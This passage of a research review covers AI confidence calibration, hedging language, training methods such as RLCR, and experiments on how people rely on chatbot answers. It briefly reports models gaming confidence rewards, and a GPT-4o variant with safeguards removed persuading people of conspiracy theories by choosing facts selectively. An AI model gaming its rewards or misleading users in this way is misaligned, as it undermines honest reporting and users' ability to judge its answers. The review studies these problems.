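A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four options as the answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answers when they appeared as their own. The average difference was 15.8 points when the researchers measured the probability the models assigned to "true", 18.1 when they asked for a percentage, and 26.8 when they asked for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

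Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. On average it added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own. When they appeared as the user's, the total was lower but still too high, at between 135% and 243%.

This is compatible with the evidence of sycophancy, even though sycophancy would lead one to expect more confidence in the user's answers. In the climate tests the user disagreed with the assistant, whereas here the user's message contained an answer but expressed no view about it. The result suggests that users could take a simple precaution by pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right, without saying who wrote it or what they think of it. The gain may be mostly in calibration, though. For percentages and phrases, ECE fell by almost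 exactly as much as average confidence did, as it would if the change of format simply lowered all the confidence scores.

### What "probably" means

A hedge could be informative even if a model used it differently from people, so long as the model used it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of further answers to the same question that did not contradict it. If a model writes "I think the limit is 4 grams" and 16 of 20 further answers are compatible with that, its confidence is 80%. The average over all its "I think" sentences in one set of questions is the level of confidence that "I think" expresses for that model on that subject.

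These meanings were fairly accurate on new questions from the same set, where they were off by 8 to 16 points on average, but on other sets they were off by 12 to 29 points. Different hedges also had similar meanings. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to another, but much of that similarity came from including sentences with no hedge in the ranking. Leaving those sentences out lowered the average correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.86 to 0.39. So it may be useful to notice whether an assistant hedges, but less useful to notice whether it writes "probably" or "possibly". And because the measure is agreement among answers, even a perfectly consistent hedge would give no warning of an error that the model always repeats.

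Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how models and people use expressions of likelihood. From earlier psychology research, they compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. "Toss-up" comes out at 50% and "definite" at 99%. They then applied these human meanings to the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 and checked whether the answers that sounded surer were more often right. This was true in seven of eight combinations of model and subject, but for GPT-4o on school arithmetic problems, the human meanings predicted correctness worse than chance. Words such as "possible" indicated much less uncertainty when models used them than when people did, so a reader may doubt an answer described as possible more than she should.

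The paper proposes calculating a separate value for each word and model from answers already marked right or wrong. This suits a program that turns the words back into numbers, but a person who reads "possible" will still take it in its ordinary sense. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, change the wording instead. Their system estimates how confident a reply sounds, corrects that estimate using graded answers, looks up hedges that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the reply with them. It treats each hedge as a spread of probabilities because readers differ over what it means. Calibration improved by up to 58% on questions similar to those used for the correction. However, language models rated how confident each hedge sounds, and people could read the hedges differently.

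### Training for better confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the score. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it states 100%.

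Under this reward, a model can't do well by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence, even though it would be perfectly calibrated. When the stated confidence equals the real chance p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work, provided that the penalty has an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and under it an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. That is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do exploit the scoring of confidence on practical datasets under some reward schemes.

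The method, called RLCR, worked very well on the kind of question used in training. On a test that requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs, ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, with nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). The model's average confidence was therefore about right, but its AUROC was only 0.69 because it gave many of its errors as much confidence as its right answers. On six other kinds of question, ECE was 0.21, still less than half the figure for ordinary training.

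Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a reason such training falls short. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces, so a model that almost never states a confidence of 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would be right.

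Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning on examples before the reinforcement learning starts. The researchers generate 50 answers to each question and attach a new confidence figure to each, halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the result for that particular answer. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%. They choose equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. The model learns the confidence figures from all of these but the reasoning only from the right answers, so that it doesn't copy mistakes. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained on mathematics:

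| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Adding CalibSFT raised accuracy by nearly two points on both kinds of question. On the other questions, which include general-knowledge quizzes and reading comprehension, calibration improved a great deal, but discrimination, which is more useful for deciding which answers to check, improved only a little.

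Training for confidence can also lower accuracy, depending on the model. Lee and Lee (2026) repeated RLCR in *RL-ARC* and compared it with ordinary training. In mathematics, RLCR left Qwen3-8B 0.6 points less accurate and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model 7.4 points less accurate (52.1% instead of 59.5%). Their method, which also has the model rate its reasoning, recovered more than half of Llama's loss and lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.28 to 0.19.

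All these models are far smaller than the ones behind the main public assistants, which may respond differently to the same training. But even an ECE of 0.09 would be too large for the woman who asked about the painkiller and her blood-pressure tablets. She needed to be about 98% sure before acting without a phone call, and if a stated 98% is off by nine points, the answer could have only an 89% chance of being right.

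## Does people's trust follow the accuracy of the answers?

An estimate of how likely an answer is to be right is of little use if the user never sees it. Assistants usually give only the answer and some supporting text, so people have to decide from these whether to believe it. To test how well people do this, researchers show them an assistant's answers without saying which are right, and record what they believe and do.

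### Measuring reliance

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the usual definition, that people rely on an AI system appropriately when they agree with it where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. But people can agree with an assistant without relying on it. Suppose Tom answers 100 quiz questions, then sees an assistant's answers and can change his own. The assistant is right on 80 questions. Tom had already got 40 of these right, and he switches to the right answer on 30 of the other 40. He now agrees with 70 of the assistant's 80 right answers, but he gave 40 of those 70 without its help.

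*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, cites a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues that deals with this problem. They count only the questions on which the advice could change the result, and they calculate two rates. The first is how often people switch to right advice after answering wrong themselves. For Tom this is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The second is how often people keep their own right answer when the advice is wrong. Of the 20 questions the assistant got wrong, Tom had got ten right himself, and he keeps his answer on four of those ten, or 40%.

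The table compares Tom with people who start from the same answers but treat the advice differently. It assumes that nobody finds the right answer to the ten questions that both Tom and the assistant got wrong.

| | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the assistant | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Switches at random, three times in four | 75% | 25% | 72.5 |
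| Tom | 75% | 40% | 74 |
| Always follows the assistant | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Judges perfectly | 100% | 100% | 90 |

Tom switches to right advice 75% of the time and to wrong advice 60% of the time. The 15-point difference shows that he can tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since someone who switched at random would switch equally often in both cases. He would still have scored higher by always following the assistant, because he rejects ten right answers and only four wrong ones.

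Experimenters can calculate these two rates only if people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which they seldom do in everyday life. The woman with the toothache, for example, had no figure of her own to keep or give up. Many experiments therefore record only how often people accept right and wrong advice, or how confident they are in each answer.

A single score for appropriate reliance can be misleading because it can rise even when people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The score rose because participants accepted more of the right advice. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

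Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing how much people rely on AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behavior.

### What people can tell from the wording

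The most direct test of discrimination is to ask people how likely each answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to do this for a model's answers to 40 questions each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose or, for trivia, to its answer being true. Participants saw only the answer and the model's written explanation of it.

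People were overconfident about the models' multiple-choice answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their ratings was about 0.29 for GPT-3.5, and for every model it was much larger than the ECE of the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. The gap is partly a result of how they chose the questions. They spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone who expected the models to do as well as usual would have been overconfident.

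They call the other difference the discrimination gap. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia. The participants' ratings had an AUROC of only 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers found no evidence that people who thought they knew a subject well were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

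In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths. People were most confident after long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident after short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that may be due to chance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators likewise recognised fewer of a chatbot's errors as its answers became more plausible and fluent.

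The second experiment also varied how sure the explanation sounded, using "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely, so wording that matched the model's internal confidence should help them. The experiment showed each question with every kind of wording, and the researchers later kept only the ratings for which wording and confidence matched. In those ratings, both gaps were smaller than with the models' ordinary explanations. Their university's press release (UC Irvine, 2025) says that the wording was linked to the model's confidence, but this was true only of the ratings they kept.

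However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to answer themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one, and participants had only their own knowledge to draw on. Someone who can check a medicine leaflet at home could make better use of the same warning.

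### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an assistant makes people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose details that few web pages mention, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

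In one experiment, people without the assistant declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In the other four, when no money was at stake, people declined between 17% and 36% of the questions without the assistant and between 1% and 6% with it. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, again with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the assistant and 9.2% with it. Since people with the assistant answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it. In the only experiment that asked about confidence, the average was 30 without the assistant and 76 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

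When nothing is at stake, a doubtful answer is no worse than a blank. The researchers therefore repeated the test with money, paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if you were more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, participants saw a reminder of the payments at every question. They declined 41% of questions without the assistant and 8% with it, and they answered 27% of all questions correctly without it and 16% with it. These rates imply an average loss over the six questions of about 3 cents without the assistant and 36 cents with it.

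Money did make people somewhat more careful. In the same experiment, they consulted the assistant on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and accuracy among those with access to it rose from 11% to 16%. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the findings were much the same.

People were too confident, but their willingness to answer made sense given that confidence. In the experiment that measured confidence, those who could use the assistant and had money at stake reported an average of 74 out of 100, well above the level at which answering pays.

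Almost all the advice in these experiments was wrong, so they can't show whether people would have accepted correct advice more readily. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when an assistant is usually right. In that case, it would be an improvement for people to give more answers.

### Following right and wrong advice

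In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short explanation.

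In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71% when its advice was right and 32% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. The next table shows how often people who consulted it followed its advice.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
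| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the first four rows, people followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, or slightly more often when they had only 30 seconds. (The effect of the time limit on the difference may be chance.)

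The last row is the most encouraging result. These participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others and followed slightly more of the right advice. So they became better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than simply trusting the assistant less. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback. The result may also depend on the puzzles, which people can check for themselves. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is wrong. The woman with the toothache couldn't use a similar calculation to find out that 6 grams of paracetamol is too much.

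Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here too. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were more confident (77%) than people without it (65%), although about half its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In Shaw and Nave's study, people who scored higher on a scale of trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice. Across the three experiments, they also gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice, so trust seems to have made them more likely to accept advice in general. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, however, people who scored high on complacency about automation were better at detecting its failures. Shaw and Nave's result is more relevant to assistants and comes from a much larger study.

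Puzzles are not much like the questions people usually ask an assistant. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people factual questions whose answers were in short YouTube videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Everyone could watch the videos, and some could also ask an assistant that had access to them. The questions came in three rounds of three. For one group, the assistant worked normally for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

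Without an assistant, people who skipped the relevant part of the video were 30 to 37 percentage points less accurate than those who watched it. With a working assistant, the gap was only 5 to 8 points. But when the assistant started giving wrong answers, the accuracy of people who skipped that part fell to about 20%. People who skipped it accounted for 45% of answers in the group with videos under a minute long and 60% in the group with longer ones. Those who watched it were only 5 to 9 points less accurate than people with no assistant, though people who choose to watch may be more careful anyway. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

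### Are true arguments more persuasive?

Experiments with single answers can't show what happens when a user argues with an assistant. The truth might have an advantage in an argument, because there is usually better evidence for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

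In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and when it argued against, belief fell by 12.1. The difference in size between these effects may be due to chance. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards had similar effects. People also rated the arguments for the theory as slightly stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them, possibly because these arguments supported an idea they already found half credible.

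The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. In the fourth experiment, which used four newer models, people wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After arguments against the theory, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that proportion by at most 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

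False beliefs were also easy to reverse. The researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief was then nearly 6 points lower than at the start. Users of ordinary assistants don't usually get such a correction.

The change in belief depended heavily on how the model behaved. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was told to raise it. With the instruction to be accurate, only about 6% of GPT-4o's checked claims for the theories were clearly false, but it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a user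 who checked every claim in such a reply might find no error and still reach a false conclusion.

These results don't show how often ordinary conversations mislead people, because most assistants that give wrong answers aren't meant to persuade anyone of a falsehood. They do suggest that the better argument won't necessarily be the more persuasive one. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to influence, whether the model's arguments supported or opposed the theory. Frequent users of AI were harder to influence.

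### Do these experiments contain too many errors?

The main objection to this evidence is that the researchers planted far more errors than people normally meet. Nearly all the advice in the film experiments was wrong, and so was about half the advice in the puzzles, but the audit of chatbots before the US midterm elections found errors in only about 14% of answers. If an assistant has usually been right, it may be sensible to follow it in an experiment too, and people can't be expected to guess that somebody has tampered with it.

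The film experiments illustrate the objection. Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same six questions. All three got the hardest wrong but often answered the others correctly. The participants did not know which model they were consulting, so someone used to a good assistant had some reason to expect right answers.

When errors are rare, a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can be worse than none. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts right and wrong answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. She accepts 88 of the right answers and four of the five wrong ones, so she rejects seven right answers to avoid one wrong one. If she gains 10 points for each right answer she accepts and loses 10 for each wrong one, she ends up with 840 points, while someone who believed everything would have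 900. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

The objection is therefore right that these acceptance rates neither predict everyday mistakes nor prove that people are foolish. But it doesn't explain why people are so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC compares the two, so it doesn't directly depend on how many answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to judge whether each answer was right, which gave them good reason to look for errors, and they still did little better than chance. A more accurate assistant would give such people fewer wrong answers to believe, but it wouldn't help them recognise the remaining ones.

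Past experience also gives people less reason to rely on unchecked answers when a mistake would do more harm. If a wrong answer lost the same user 90 points instead of 10, believing everything would earn her 500 points, and rejecting answers on her weak judgement would earn about 520. Checking every answer, at 2 points each, would earn 750. An assistant's good record can therefore give her reason to believe its answers without giving her reason to act on them unchecked. The experiments involved only small sums, so they can't show how many people would check an answer about their medicines. The people who skipped a video of less than a minute had little to lose, and the six right answers they had already seen gave them some reason to trust the assistant. Those six answers were weak evidence, though, because an assistant that is right only 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting six in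 a row right.

### Learning from errors

Past experience is also a biased sample, because users seldom learn which answers were wrong. Suppose an assistant has given the woman 100 answers about medicines, ten of them wrong, and she has found out about two. If she counts the rest as right, she will think the assistant is right 98% of the time. At that accuracy, she could just about justify acting on the answer about the painkiller and her blood-pressure tablets without ringing the pharmacist. At the true rate of 90%, the expected loss from a wrong answer is 9 points, whereas she would lose only 2 by ringing.

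The errors people notice are probably not typical either. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper, which was about poetry workshops on environmental change and did not study memory. Any other reader would have had to open the paper to discover the mistake. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it shows why someone could use an assistant for years without noticing them.

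People who do notice errors seem to respond sensibly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people about their everyday use of language models. Their trust varied with the situation, including its perceived risk and the stakes, and with their earlier experience and knowledge of the subject. Hallucinations had not made them distrust the models altogether. This behavior is close to what the arithmetic of checking supports, and it is further evidence against reading the experiments as showing that users believe everything.

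But the study relies on self-reports, and people can report adjusting only to errors they found. Trusting an assistant less on medicines than on films also doesn't help anyone decide which of its answers about medicines to doubt. Ryser and colleagues' participants mentioned using intuition for that, but the ratings in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments suggest intuition is a weak guide. The woman would learn more by choosing ten of the assistant's answers about medicines at random and looking each one up, including those that seemed obviously right. Ten answers are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they could reveal plausible errors she wouldn't have thought to check.

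## Do statements of confidence and uncertainty help people judge an answer?

An assistant could spare people some of this checking by marking the answers most likely to be wrong. This helps only if four conditions hold. The model must assign more confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The user must then notice the signal, interpret it as the developer intended, and act on it, for instance by opening the leaflet. Acting on it takes time and requires a better source than the assistant.

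Readers can miss, misunderstand or ignore a statement of doubt, and these losses add up. Suppose an assistant marks 20 of 100 answers as doubtful and, like the answers Omar doubted, those 20 include six of its ten errors. If the woman with the toothache notices four in five of the marks, understands four in five of those she notices, and follows up four in five of those she understands, she follows up about half the marks and catches about three errors. The other seven get through, although no single step loses many marks.

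People may respond to an expression of doubt by rejecting right and wrong answers alike, which lowers their trust without helping them tell the two apart. If they got better at telling them apart, the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones would widen. In several experiments, researchers deliberately assigned signals without regard to accuracy, so doubtful wording appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. These experiments show how a signal affects people whether or not it matches the answer's accuracy.

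### One reply with one label

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults who regularly use AI a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's reply. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct reply and others an incorrect one, such as a labetalol dose five times too high. Some saw no indicator. The rest saw one of these:

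- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with a sentence in the reply that sounded sure or unsure

When people rated the accuracy of replies on a five-point scale, replies marked with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked with low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct replies also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so stated confidence affected ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. By a rough calculation from these figures, if one person rated a correct reply and another rated an incorrect one, the correct reply would get the higher rating only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the AI's stated certainty affected people's confidence in their own decisions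 more than its correctness did.

Warren and colleagues put high and low confidence on correct and incorrect replies alike, so the labels could not have helped anyone tell which replies were correct. The experiment does test whether people notice such labels and respond to them, and they did, though the response was small. The effects of the label and of whether the reply was correct added up, so a correct reply with high confidence would score about 0.3 points more than an incorrect one with low confidence. This suggests that even a label that is never wrong might bring only a small gain, raising the 55% to roughly 60%.

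The researchers then told people whether the reply had been correct. Trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points when the reply was correct and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. Most people already thought the reply fairly accurate, so they learned less from hearing that it was correct than from hearing that it was wrong. On average, trust fell a little more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence indicators may therefore be preferable. Such indicators might protect a chatbot's reputation, but lowering every score would not help users find the errors.

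One screenshot is limited evidence for judging any of these designs. Participants didn't have to make a decision and couldn't learn from experience whether "high confidence" meant anything, so the effects may be smaller than in real use. On the other hand, they had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating its accuracy, which is more attention than a label normally gets.

The same paper includes a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, in which 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, while looking the matter up online was the most common. Developers who want people to notice a confidence signal will probably have to show it without waiting for users to ask. Users may also underestimate their need for it. In the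 survey, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the near-chance ratings that Steyvers and colleagues recorded.

### What does "85% confident" mean?

Before the survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about designs like these. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the confidence number meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the reply that was accurate or as how closely the reply followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation within the hour.

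These readings lead to different decisions. If the woman with the toothache reads 85% as a probability, it is high enough for her to walk to the pharmacy, but not to take the painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets without ringing first. If she thinks it means somebody has checked the answer, she takes the painkiller without ringing. If she thinks 85% of the reply is accurate, she can't tell whether the dose is in the other 15%. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but they do show that a well-calibrated number can still fail at the third link.

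Words are no more reliable, because readers interpret hedges differently and models rate "possible" as likelier than people do, which *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also found. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites older psychology experiments in which the same expression suggested a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. So readers may think "a small chance" of liver damage is likelier than "a small chance" of a headache.

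Most of the interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact than labels. But in the experiment, people who saw a percentage trusted the chatbot less at first than people who saw a plain label. This may not be a fault, because some of them saw "30%", which is a blunter warning than "low confidence", and a low number should reduce people's trust if they understand it.

### Matched and mismatched confidence

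An AI's advice helps people less when its stated confidence is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people guess which of three cities a photo showed, then see an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, then decide again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was calibrated, by 7.2 when it was overconfident and by 6.5 when it was underconfident. People accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Only 26% of people in the overconfident group and 29% in the underconfident group noticed that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated.

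Li and colleagues then ran the experiment with another 126 people, told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. In principle they only had to add ten points to the AI's stated confidence or subtract ten from it, but instead they trusted its predictions less, even though it was right as often as before. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI but rejected more right ones, and their results were not significantly better.

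Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger benefit from confidence that fits the answer. In their experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's advice given with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The advice was right on ten puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 where it was "miscalibrated".

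Calibration normally describes many answers together, but Fregosi and colleagues call a single piece of advice calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The advice was calibrated in this sense on eight puzzles. On seven others it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and on five the confidence was medium. So the experiment compares perfectly reliable confidence signals with consistently misleading ones.

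The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which translate roughly into the shares in this table.

| | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence matched the advice | 65% | 13% |
| Confidence was reversed | 15% | 32% |

These results include both the clearest success and the clearest failure of discrimination in the literature so far. The gap is about 50 points in the first row and negative in the second. People noticed the labels, understood them and acted on them, so how well their trust followed accuracy depended on whether the labels were right. Everyone saw both accurate and misleading labels. Over the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label pointed the right way on eight and the wrong way on seven, so following it was hardly better than tossing a coin.

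We can't assume that real assistants would produce the same 20-point gain, because no model's confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Everyone in the study who received advice also saw a label, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from each. Each puzzle always appeared with the same label and in the same place, so some puzzles may simply have been easier to correct. That also weakens the researchers' suggestion that people sensed which labels fitted, which depends on slightly higher ratings of usefulness (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale).

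In one experiment, people learned with practice to correct for an AI's misleading statements of confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds in which they saw a cloud of coloured dots for a second, then an AI's opinion about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, as a percentage. They had to guess whether the AI was right. The numbers of dots were equal, so the percentage was the only useful clue. People guessed correctly 55% to 62% of the time in the first ten rounds and 86% to 88% in the last ten, whether the AI was well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident.

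A fourth group had an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants were still right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds. People seem to find it much easier to correct for confidence that is consistently too high or too low than to treat low confidence as a sign that the AI is right.

This result is encouraging for the third link, but everyday use seldom meets the study's conditions. People learned the truth after every round, and the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones well enough that an ideal observer could have scored 97%. In Steyvers and colleagues' earlier study, the models' internal confidence was a weaker signal, with an AUROC of about 0.75. A user who has a signal that weak and rarely gets feedback might need years to learn how often an assistant's "85%" answers are correct, and the developer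 would have replaced the model before then.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge in the reply is harder to overlook than a label beneath it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 96% for "I am certain it's". However, real replies contain more than a hedge and an answer, and users can look things up.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw replies from an AI search engine, which were right on four of the questions. The first of these groups saw no hedges. In the second, a random half of the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's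 not clear, but it seems".

People who saw AI answers without hedges got 64% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person hedges got 73% right, and those who saw impersonal hedges got 68%, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. The group without any AI did best, at 74%.

| | Agreed with right replies | Agreed with wrong replies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
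| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
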